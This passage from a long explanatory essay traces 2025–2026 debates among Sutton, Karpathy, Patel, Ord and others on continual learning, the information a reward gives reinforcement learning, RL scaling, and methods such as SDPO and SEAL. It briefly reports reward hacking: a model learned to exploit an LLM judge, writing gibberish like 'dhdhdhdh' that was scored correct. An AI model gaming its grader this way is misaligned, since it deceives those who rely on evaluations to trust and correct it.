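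An agent can use such predictions before it does something irreversible. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and keep looking if the model predicted failure. With up to four of these checks, Claude's success rate rose from 61% to 65% and GPT-5's from 51% to about 54%. Allowing 50 checks removed most of both gains.

Real software is harder to predict. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares models' predictions with 2,170 actual responses from terminals, websites, phones and other tools. GPT-5.4 scored highest among models without special training, at 58 out of 100, and models were generally weakest on facts. No model reached 38 points on web searches. A person couldn't list the results of an unfamiliar search either, so some of this shortfall reflects missing information more than a missing world model.

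*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict the paths of planets very well. When the researchers examined the forces it inferred, they found a nonsensical law in place of Newton's. This supports Sutton's suspicion that predicting well is not the same as knowing how the world works. But the network learned from orbits, not from what people wrote about them. Sutton's transition model would also learn by predicting observations, so it could go wrong in the same way.

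### Which objections apply after reinforcement learning

Patel brought up the mathematics medals in the interview to show that a language model can have a goal. Sutton accepted that a system searching for a proof has a goal, but said that mathematics is about computing consequences, whereas an agent has to learn about the empirical world. Developers were also already training agents to work on computers, where they edit files, run tests, read the errors and try again before a program judges the result. These agents' actions change something outside the model, and the tests supply ground truth. The objections about goals and ground truth therefore apply to pretraining and to fine-tuning on examples, but not to this kind of training.

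The objection about predicting events still partly holds, for a reason Sutton didn't mention in the interview. An agent in training reads the computer's responses, but the usual methods don't train it to predict them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for developers, gives a strict rule that fine-tuning on recorded attempts should count only the model's own tokens towards the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If the tools' responses counted too, the guide warns, the model might invent a response instead of calling the tool. The rule also excludes users' messages. So although pretraining on dialogue teaches a model to predict both speakers, this later stage trains it only on its own side, which gives some support to Sutton's remark that a chatbot doesn't predict how people will reply.

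*ECHO* (2026) describes the same omission in reinforcement learning. The model processes all the terminal output, "yet none of it enters the loss". If an agent runs a command, gets an error it didn't expect, and the whole attempt fails, training may make that command less likely, but it doesn't directly teach the agent to expect the error.

Patel had suggested in October that training a language model on everything it observes would be the nearest thing to Sutton's transition model. Researchers had told him that the simplest version didn't work very well. In 2026, research groups tried more careful versions. *ECHO* adds a second loss for predicting the terminal's responses, without requiring extra attempts. Many of the tokens in those responses, such as timestamps, are close to random, and the ordinary loss pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. *Policy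 and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces −log p with 1 − p, which weakens the push a thousandfold for a token with a probability of 0.001. Lowering 1 − p is the same as raising the expected reward, so this is the one-token reinforcement learning from Patel's argument. *Model What Matters* (2026) instead selects which observations the model should learn to predict.

The Qwen team's results suggest that such training helps agents act. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict the next response, without letting it call tools. It then did better on several kinds of agent tests, gaining 11.3 points on Claw-Eval, whose tasks were absent from the training. The danger that *What Broke & Why* describes may be real, but it doesn't rule out teaching a model to predict its environment.

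All of this happens before release, so Sutton's objection about surprise still applies to an agent with fixed weights, however much reinforcement learning it has had. The agent can read an unexpected error, try something else and leave a note for the next session, but the error doesn't change its weights. Ground truth also becomes scarce again after release, because most users have no automatic test for the work they ask for. Javed told Sequoia Capital about a partial exception, the programming tool Cursor, whose makers update its autocomplete model with data from many users at once. He considered this an inefficient kind of continual learning, because he wanted to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

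## October 2025: Karpathy says useful agents will take a decade

Andrej Karpathy's interview with Patel came out on 17 October, three weeks after Sutton's. Unlike Sutton, who wanted to start again without a language model, Karpathy thought developers were right to start with one but still had most of the work ahead of them. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had declared 2025 the year of agents, and Karpathy told Patel that "the decade of agents" would be more accurate.

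### What was to take ten years

Karpathy used "agent" to mean something an employer could take on like an employee or an intern. He used the programming tools Claude Code and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive. But nobody could give them an intern's job, because "they just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input besides text, couldn't operate a computer properly, and lacked continual learning. He expected solving these problems to take about a decade. Continual learning therefore matters less to his forecast than to Patel's, because solving it would still have left the other three problems.

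Karpathy's ten-year estimate was an intuition, shaped by how often he had heard reputable people predict that progress would come sooner than it did. He had also tried to build agents too early himself, at OpenAI, where he worked on Universe, a project to train agents that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, which can already interpret a web page. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed that people had tried to build agents too early, but thought this was a reason to expect them sooner now, because new abilities tend to follow quickly once the groundwork exists.

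Karpathy had also just finished nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small imitation of ChatGPT from start to finish, and had found AI agents little help with it. For example, he had written his own routine for keeping eight chips in step during training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. This is evidence against the view that context can replace learning, because the models had the correct information in context and still followed their training. Karpathy concluded that models were bad at code nobody had written before. AI research needs a lot of such code, so he doubted that automated research would bring AGI soon. He also thought that training methods needed three to five more major changes, partly because reinforcement learning learns so little from each attempt.

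### Turning a day's context into lasting weights

Karpathy's comparison of the weights to a hazy recollection and the context window to working memory leaves out a step that people seem to have. He thought that a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and that in sleep the brain distils part of it into its own weights. Language models had no equivalent. Patel asked whether one might emerge by itself if reinforcement learning rewarded models for remembering things across sessions. Karpathy doubted it, and sketched what developers would have to build:

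1. After a day's work, the model goes over what happened, at length.
2. It writes new training material about it.
3. It trains on this material, perhaps changing only a LoRA that belongs to one user.

In Patel's case, the model would analyze why he had rewritten its paragraph, generate more passages in the same style and train on them overnight. Karpathy also expected context windows to become very long, but he thought models would still need this step. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that anyone knows what sleep does. He agreed that current training wouldn't produce the step automatically, but he suspected that other techniques could. Researchers have since built working versions of parts of this step.

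Writing the new material is difficult because a model's answers vary too little. Karpathy said that if he asked a model to reflect on a book chapter, the result would look reasonable, but ten attempts would all be much the same. He said ChatGPT has only about three jokes. He called such models "silently collapsed", because no single answer shows the problem, and warned that a model gets much worse if it keeps training on its own answers.

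A small calculation shows how the narrowing can increase with each round of training. Suppose a model knows ten jokes and is equally likely to tell each one. It tells ten, with some repeats, and its makers train the next version to tell jokes in exactly those proportions. On average, only about 6.5 of the ten jokes survive the first round, and lost jokes can't return in later rounds. The chance that two jokes in a row differ starts at 90% and falls on average by a tenth of its value each round, to about 31% after ten rounds.

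With a thousand jokes per round instead of ten, the loss would be only 0.1% a round, so a developer who generates enough material can avoid most of it. A worse problem is that chat models' answers vary little to begin with. Karpathy thought developers had let this happen because most tasks don't need varied answers. They could reward variety, but if they pushed too hard, the model might drift into very rare words or a language of its own. He hadn't run these experiments. The danger is probably smaller than he suggests for an agent with a job, because it receives comments and results every day that it didn't write. In the example, jokes from real people would replace some of the lost ones.

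### A model that remembers less

Karpathy had answered Sutton's case for learning from scratch by pointing out that animals don't learn from scratch. A zebra can run a few minutes after birth because evolution built the ability in. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet text, which he called "crappy evolution". Patel objected that human DNA, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to describe every connection in a brain, so it must mostly supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining gives a model knowledge and also forms the internal procedures that let it learn in context and solve problems.

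Karpathy wanted to keep a model's procedures and remove most of its facts, leaving what he called a "cognitive core". A model can memorise a random string of characters after one or two passes, which no person can do. Karpathy considered people's weaker memory an advantage because it forces them to look for patterns. He thought a core might need only a billion weights, when the best models had about a trillion. It would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. He argued that large models need their size because their pretraining data is mostly garbage, such as lists of stock prices, and most of their weights go into remembering it. Better models could pick out cleaner text, and developers could then train the small model to imitate a large one. Patel wondered why the core shouldn't be smaller still, since a recent open model with 20 billion weights already beat the original GPT-4, which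 he put at over a trillion.

Mowshowitz predicted that the idea would prove wrong. He thought that knowledge is part of thinking well, and that a version of himself with equal intelligence but far less knowledge would in practice be rather dumb. One of his readers defended Karpathy by saying that knowledge causes trouble during training. If a model already remembers the answer to an exercise, reinforcement learning rewards it for remembering, and it never has to learn to work the answer out. That is a good reason to keep remembered answers out of the exercises, but it doesn't show that a finished model would be better off without its knowledge. The nanochat episode doesn't settle the question either, since the models might have needed only to give more weight to Karpathy's code.

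A cognitive core would also make learning after release more important, because an agent that starts with few facts has to look up or learn nearly everything about its job.

### The march of nines

Karpathy took many of his intuitions from self-driving cars, having led Tesla's work on them from 2017 to 2022. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly finished. In 2025 he still considered it unfinished because few self-driving cars were on the road and they weren't yet economical.

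Karpathy explains that reliability improves one "nine" at a time. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. Reaching 99% adds the second and 99.9% the third, and each takes about as much work as the one before. In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines.

The nines matter for office work because jobs consist of many steps. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of finishing it is the success rate per step multiplied by itself 100 times:

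| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

At Tesla's pace, an agent would take five to seven and a half years to get from the top row to the bottom row. Karpathy didn't make this calculation, but the result is close to his estimate of a decade.

Patel doubted the analogy with self-driving cars because much of the work on them had gone into perception and common sense, which language models already provide, and because another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that software spreads much more easily than anything physical. He was less sure how much the models already provided, and he thought mistakes in code could be even worse than mistakes on the road, since one security hole can expose the personal data of millions of people. He also suspected that remote operators were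 helping the driverless cars more than passengers realised. He expected something similar in call centres, where AI might do 80% of the work while each remaining person supervised five AIs.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that every step has to be nearly perfect. A program's tests can catch a mistake before it does any harm, but drivers have no such check. Tests that catch nine mistakes in ten cut the number that get through tenfold, which adds a nine of reliability. The argument is therefore much stronger for work that nobody can check or undo than for ordinary programming. Mowshowitz added that progress in self-driving was no longer so slow. Waymo had gone from 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, which he took to be the early part of an exponential curve.

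### Is a decade long?

Mowshowitz thought a decade was an "eternity" to wait for useful agents, though he found the estimate less strange if Karpathy meant full AGI. He believed missing context and trouble with specific tasks limited agents outside programming more than a lack of intelligence did. He also didn't see continual learning as a separate ability, and thought sample efficiency mattered more.

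Karpathy and Mowshowitz disagreed most about whether AI progress speeds up. Karpathy expected AI in 2035 to differ from AI in 2025 about as much as 2025 differed from 2015. He had once rebuilt a 1989 neural network that recognised handwritten digits. He halved its error rate using algorithms developed over the following 33 years, but to go further he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. He concluded that everything has to improve together. Mowshowitz replied that more of one ingredient can make up for too little of another, and that money and AI's own help with research were already speeding up progress. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because Karpathy's experiment shows that algorithms, data and computing power all contributed, but not how fast they will improve in the next ten years.

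Many people heard the interview as bad news for AI. Fortune (2025) quoted one chief executive who wrote that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Karpathy then wrote on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". He called his timelines five to ten times as pessimistic as those at San Francisco's AI house parties, but still optimistic compared with those of the sceptics. Mowshowitz pointed out that this would mean the partygoers expected AGI in one or two years, while most people he followed expected it in four to ten. Karpathy's forecast was at the late end of that range.

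### What Karpathy said in 2026

Karpathy changed his mind about programming agents within about two months. In November 2025 he was writing about 80% of his code by hand, and by December agents were writing 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He believed the models had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. In March 2026 he told the podcast No Priors that people now took agents for granted, and that he spent 16 hours a day telling his own agents what to do. In May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

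Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that Karpathy "completely reversed his view". That is fair for programming, where he had called the agents' work "slop". But he said "they just don't work" about AI interns, at a time when he was already using programming agents daily. He also still had complaints after the change. The Decoder lists several from his post about it, including that agents acted on wrong assumptions without checking them and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. These resemble his complaints about nanochat. The list doesn't include a lack of memory, so better models had evidently made agents useful to him without continual learning.

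In a talk that spring, described in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said he was becoming the bottleneck because he still had to understand what was worth building and direct the agents. An intern also needs direction, but usually less after six months.

By October 2026 Karpathy was describing far more capable systems. In a long post, which the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 covers in *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, he estimated that 20 million people use the best commercial models for technical work and had seen agents complete, from a single instruction, projects that used to take people weeks or months. Perhaps 5,000 people had access to the strongest systems inside the AI companies, where thousands of agents worked together for weeks at a time. He said that less than a year earlier he had been typing code one character at a time.

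The same post explains why many people in other jobs still found AI of little use. Ordinary writing and advice lack the checkable results that reinforcement learning needs, and companies put most of their effort into the abilities that earn the most money.

Karpathy gave no new date for the AI intern or for AGI in these statements, so he changed his assessment of agents without publicly revising his forecast. For programming, ten years was clearly far too long, since an intern who can finish a month's project from one instruction would be exceptional. The forecast could still hold for an agent that can join any office and remember what its colleagues tell it. But Karpathy had based it partly on the belief that models couldn't write new kinds of code and so wouldn't speed up AI research much, and a year later he was working at an AI company and writing almost none of his code by hand.

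## September to November 2025: How little a model learns from one rewarded attempt

Karpathy's low opinion of reinforcement learning was one reason he expected AGI to take a decade. "Reinforcement learning is terrible," he told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, though he thought everything before it was much worse. A model may work on a problem for a minute and get back only a single number indicating whether it was right or wrong, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw". That autumn John Schulman, Toby Ord and Patel each worked out how little information a model gets this way. Their answers matter for learning on the job, where clear results are much rarer than in training.

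### The most that a pass or a fail can reveal

Information theory measures information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. Learning that an event with probability q has happened provides −log₂ q bits, so less likely events provide more information.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem with probability p, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A success carries −log₂ p bits and happens in a share p of attempts. A failure carries −log₂(1 − p) bits and happens in the rest. The average for one attempt is therefore

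H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

No training method can get more information than this from the reward. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a success provides 6.6 bits, but each failure provides only 0.0145 bits because failure was so likely. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. It peaks at 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, then falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 100%.

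In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from every token. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, gives rough figures in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token carries up to 16 bits for a model that knows nothing, and about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. For most of pretraining he puts it at about 3, because the earlier text makes the next token fairly predictable. An attempt of 10,000 tokens compares with that as follows:

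| Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Bits per token, at most | Pretraining's 3 bits per token, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.0000011 | 2.6 million |

In Karpathy's example, a model gets three right answers in 100 attempts, which together yield about 19 bits of information. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes a million tokens to get those 19 bits. The same amount of pretraining text would contain about three million bits.

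### Schulman's test and Ord's longer tasks

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument with colleagues in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. They also tested how small a LoRA can be and still learn as well as the whole model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA for this model has three million weights, so it should have had room for everything the reward could teach. In the test, it learned as well as the full model, which has eight billion weights.

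When the same researchers fine-tuned models on written examples, which provide a signal at every token, small LoRAs fell behind once they ran out of capacity. That contrast is good evidence that rewards contain little information, though it doesn't measure how much of that information the model absorbed. Schulman and colleagues also counted 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. At one bit per attempt, that comes to two-thirds of a megabyte.

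Ord was more concerned with where the field was heading. DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and the May 2025 version used 23,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guessed that a model writes about a million tokens, for which the reward provides less than one bit of information. He based his estimate that the new way of training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour on these figures. He cited the writer Steve Newman's warning that a model practising on month-long projects would improve very slowly, since it would get a single bit from each.

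Ord described these figures as upper limits. A model may learn much less than pretraining offers, and much of what it does learn is of little use.

### Patel adds the success rate

In November, Patel wrote a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast that splits the problem into two factors:

bits per unit of computing = attempts per unit of computing × bits per attempt

He thought people had noticed that each attempt takes a lot of compute but had overlooked how little a model learns from one when it usually fails. Suppose a model is given "The sky is" and assigns "blue" a probability of 0.001%. In pretraining, it sees the right word once and gains 16.6 bits of information. If it learned only from rewarded guesses, it would need about 100,000 guesses to produce "blue" once.

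Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing power. A model improving from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in ten would then use three-quarters of its computing power while succeeding less than once in 100 attempts, when the reward gives it almost no information. Patel used this to explain why reinforcement learning needs exercises that get harder as the model improves, and why it had worked so well for programs that played games against themselves, where an equally strong opponent keeps the success rate near 50%.

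Patel also wrongly calculated that a reward carries more information than the right answer once the success rate passes 50%. Someone who knows the right answer also knows whether a guess was correct, so the reward can't tell them more. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that if a question has only two possible answers, the reward and the right answer provide the same amount of information. Patel had compared the information in one answer with an average over successes and failures. The mistake makes little difference to his main point, since a wrong attempt at a long task rules out only one of countless possibilities.

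### Wrong turns in a right answer

Karpathy also objected that training uses the one bit it gets to reinforce the whole of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the answer. A person who had solved the problem would look back and decide which parts had helped.

Much of this noise cancels out. Common training algorithms, including the one Schulman and colleagues used, subtract the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem, so that failures count against whatever they contain. With three successes in 100, each success counts for +0.97 and each failure for −0.03. Suppose 33 of the attempts include a pointless detour:

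- If one of the 33 succeeds, the detour's total is 0.97 − 32 × 0.03 = 0.01, so training hardly affects it.
- If two happen to succeed, the total is 1.94 − 31 × 0.03 = 1.01, and the model learns to take the detour more often.

Karpathy is therefore right about any one problem with few successes. Over thousands of problems, though, training strengthens an irrelevant habit about as often as it weakens it. A company can pay for that many attempts in training, but an employee rarely gets to do the same task 100 times and compare the results.

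### Why a few bits can be enough

Even so, reinforcement learning had produced the best reasoning models of 2025. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, accepted the information argument and found reinforcement learning's success mysterious. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he notes that a model can go from barely managing a task to nearly perfect results within hundreds or thousands of training steps, with strong gains sometimes appearing within ten.

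Ord and Patel had both accepted part of his explanation, that some bits are worth more than others. A reward can show whether a program works, which is what its user cares about, while most of what pretraining teaches has little to do with any given task. Ten steps of DeepSeek's training, at 512 attempts a step, supply at most 5,120 bits, but picking out an approach that a model already uses once in 1,000 attempts takes only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Teaching a language from scratch takes far more, and Millidge agrees that rewards can't do it.

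The model's starting point therefore matters a great deal. At a success rate of one in 1,000, all 16 attempts in a group at the same problem fail 98% of the time. Subtracting the group's average reward then leaves zero for every attempt, and learning stops, as *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. At a success rate of 50%, this almost never happens. Pretraining raises models' success rates into the useful range, with help from mid-training, in which the model reads many examples of the kind of work it will later practise. According to 张's summary of their discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge told Patel in September 2026 that mid-training takes a model 80% of the way to its final state.

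Millidge also thinks that imitation mixes the useful signal with too much noise. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts provides a signal at every token, yet he says the result is worse than with reinforcement learning. He blames the tokens that have no bearing on success. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the reward is 1 or 0, the simplest form of reinforcement learning also raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts, as Karpathy complained. Reinforcement learning's advantage probably comes in large part from the failures, which fine-tuning discards.

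Ord expected the shortage of information to limit the breadth of what models learned. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities their makers hadn't aimed for, because pretraining covered everything from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. He thought such unplanned abilities would become rarer. Millidge's article likewise describes the gains from reinforcement learning as narrow. But in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Millidge said that some generalisation was already visible in practice.

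According to 张, Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, said in the same discussion that reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that a model keeps its older skills as it continues to learn. For the same reason, it adds little new knowledge. A preference for clips with bold openings might take only a few bits to learn, because the model can already recognise a bold opening. Rewards are a poor way to teach the names and duties of everyone at a company, because those facts are new to the model.

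### Feedback that explains the failure

A reward could carry more than one bit if it gave partial credit. Ord thought this might help, but he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score. Developers could also reward each step of an attempt, but Karpathy told Patel that this had proved difficult because nobody has a simple automatic way to score a half-finished solution. Companies therefore use another language model as the judge, and the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors. He recalled a model that suddenly seemed to have mastered mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly but trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", and the judge rated them as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but it would still give high scores to countless other wrong answers.

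Written feedback offers another way. Researchers at ETH Zurich, MIT and elsewhere developed a method called SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Applied to a program that fails, it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes the program, and the computer returns an error message, perhaps that line 12 reads past the end of a list.
2. The same model receives the problem again, now with the error message, and computes how likely it would be to write each token of the failed program.
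3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the message move towards its probabilities with it.

The two sets of probabilities nearly agree at most tokens, so the model changes little there. At the mistake, the informed version might shift most of its probability from "n" to "n − 1". The model can then learn from the failed attempt where the error was and what to write instead, while a reward of 0 indicates only that something was wrong.

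In tests on scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming, SDPO learned from fewer attempts than strong versions of ordinary reinforcement learning and reached higher accuracy. The researchers also used it to train the model on single hard questions while the model was trying to solve them. Trained this way, the model needed a third as many attempts to have the same chance of finding a solution as a model that simply kept trying. Ordinary reinforcement learning learns nothing from such a question until the first success. SDPO helped even when the computer returned only pass or fail, because it could use a successful attempt as feedback on the failed ones.

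*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach. The model reads a critique of its first attempt, writes a second, and is then trained to produce the better answer on the first try, without the critique.

These methods depend on the model already understanding the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) notes that if a model's answers are no better after it reads a comment, there is no reason to expect training on them to help. An error message with a line number is easy to use, but a model may not know what to change when told that a clip feels flat, which is the kind of comment Patel's editors get.

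### Checking the million-fold estimate

Ord's second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, came out on 20 October 2025 and used OpenAI's own charts. He concluded that developers would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning to get an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He reasoned as follows:

1. OpenAI's chart for its first reasoning model, o1, shows scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times as much computing to think with raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%.
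2. The second line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training. A later chart fits this, with 10,000 times as much training taking the score from about 26% to 88%.
3. Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times as much pretraining as the last. Two earlier estimates put the equivalent in thinking time at about 1,000 times.
4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking time, so 1,000 becomes 1,000,000.

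Companies could afford the early gains from reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. Ord estimated that they had increased it about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI seemed to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Another million-fold increase would take a million data centres like the one that trained Grok 4. Ord thought one more jump beyond GPT-5 was possible, after which scaling would no longer be cheap.

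The estimate combines several rough readings. Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), notes that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 chart, and that the slopes are based on a handful of points. It also cites much smaller-scale experiments in which a newer training method improved more than twice as fast as a standard one with each tenfold increase in computing. If that held for large models, Ord's six factors of ten (a million) would shrink to three (a thousand).

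The information argument doesn't fully explain the slope either. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The curve rises more slowly if attempts get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps.

Companies kept scaling up reinforcement learning anyway. In January 2026, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that more reinforcement learning was producing major gains. By October, Karpathy was describing agents that finished weeks of work from one instruction. Ord seems to have been wrong to expect that progress from reinforcement learning was nearly over. His figure for the methods of 2024 could still be about right, because companies don't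 disclose how much of the later progress came from extra computing rather than better algorithms and exercises.

### Why companies buy practice for every skill

Patel cited the million-fold estimate in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, but his main argument didn't depend on it. AI companies were paying an industry of suppliers to build training environments, in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close, because people can start work without first rehearsing every program they might ever use.

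He quoted an earlier post by Millidge, who compared the industry to the makers of expert systems in past decades, who paid specialists to turn their thinking into code. Companies now pay doctors and PhDs to write out examples of their reasoning. Millidge took this as a sign that models still lack the core of learning that AGI needs, and moved his own AGI forecast slightly later.

Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel agreed, but thought this missed the point because another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks, some of which change from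 day to day. In his view, employers value people because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

Patel accepted that it's more efficient to teach a model to use browsers and other common tools once, before release, than to have every copy learn this separately. But he thought people underestimated how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

Others told Patel that companies only need enough reinforcement learning to build an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century. He added that an AI researcher doesn't need to practise making PowerPoint slides. One reader replied in a comment on the essay that such systems only have to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is 5 to 15 years away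 at the current pace, the reader wrote, they might achieve it in one to three.

The same reader suggested that a company's AIs could learn as a group. They would notice which skills they lacked, build exercises for them and train on the results. If the AIs needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person but had 10,000 copies at work, they would still learn a job ten times as fast. This could work for skills that many customers need, but it would help the biologist less, because the AIs would have only one laboratory's slides to learn from.

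The macrophage example is more convincing than the inference from what companies buy. A company that expected models to learn on the job in 2028 would still want something to sell in 2026. Practice on many different tasks might also make a model good at learning new ones, and in June 2026 Patel himself described the companies' bet that way.

### Tasks that nobody can restart

That description comes from the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. In it Patel asks why AI had improved so much more slowly at operating computers than at programming, when it's easy to check whether an order went through. He answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it over and over from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a program with a missing feature, but if they all practised the same checkout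 on Amazon, it would detect and block them.

Developers get around this by building copies of Gmail, Slack and other common software. That was slow work in 2026, but Patel expected coding agents to take it over, and thought computer use might soon be solved. Other work is harder to copy. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts to collect about 8 bits of information, but nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times to find out which decision made the difference. The result may also take years to arrive.

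Companies hope that training models on tasks that can be restarted will prepare them for tasks that can't. Patel says whether it will is an open empirical question. Even if it does, he argues, whatever a model learns in a long session is wasted unless it is stored in the weights. He proposes self-distillation like SDPO's, with everything the model saw during the session in place of the error message. This doesn't require a checkable result, as long as the model drew the right lessons in context.

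He had also come to see an advantage in the small number of bits, because an update that changes only what affects the outcome leaves the rest of the model alone, which reduces forgetting. More speculatively, he proposes that the model build simulations of a user's work and practise in them, which he calls dreaming. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, played dozens of imagined games for each real step, so it could probably beat a human novice after two hours with a new Atari game, though a company is much harder to simulate.

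Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and, after a thumbs up, train on what it had learned that week. By the formula above, each rating carries at most one bit, or 52 bits a year. Nearly everything the AI learned would therefore come from its own interpretation of events, and the rating would only determine whether to keep it. If the week went well even though the AI had learned something false, the training would add that mistake to its weights, much as training reinforces the wrong turns in Karpathy's example when the final answer is right.

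## June 2025 to 2026: Methods that let a model change its own weights

Patel's weekly training cycle, like Karpathy's earlier overnight one, was only a proposal, but researchers were already testing parts of both. Such a system needs something to train on, and the training must preserve the model's older abilities. The training also has to work thousands of times in a row, and few published tests repeat it nearly that many times.

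### A model that writes its own training data

Four months before Karpathy's interview, researchers at MIT had published a way for a model to write its own training material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call their method SEAL. It consists of one loop inside another. The inner loop teaches the model a passage of text:

1. The model reads the passage and lists statements that follow from it.
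2. Fine-tuning on the list changes a LoRA attached to the model.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it again.

The outer loop uses reinforcement learning to improve the lists. The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, the inner loop tries them all, and the model then trains on whichever list led to the best answers. After two rounds, the model breaks passages down into simple statements that are easier to learn.

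The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on 974 questions about 200 new passages. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's list, without the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

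Training on the passage itself achieved almost nothing, probably because it teaches a model to continue those particular sentences rather than to answer questions that present the same facts differently. The lists helped a lot. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 is too small to mean much on single passages but more convincing with 200 passages. Still, the model gets fewer than half the answers right, so this training is a poor substitute for putting the passages in the context window, where the model understands them well.

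SEAL also learned to choose settings for its own training. Given a visual puzzle from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, a model with one billion weights chose how to vary the examples and how fast to train on them. Its choices led to the right answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), up from 20% without the outer loop. The attempts covered eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. In principle, a model could write any program to change itself, including one that improves its scaffolding. But *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that its own experiments and SEAL's let the model control only its training data and settings.

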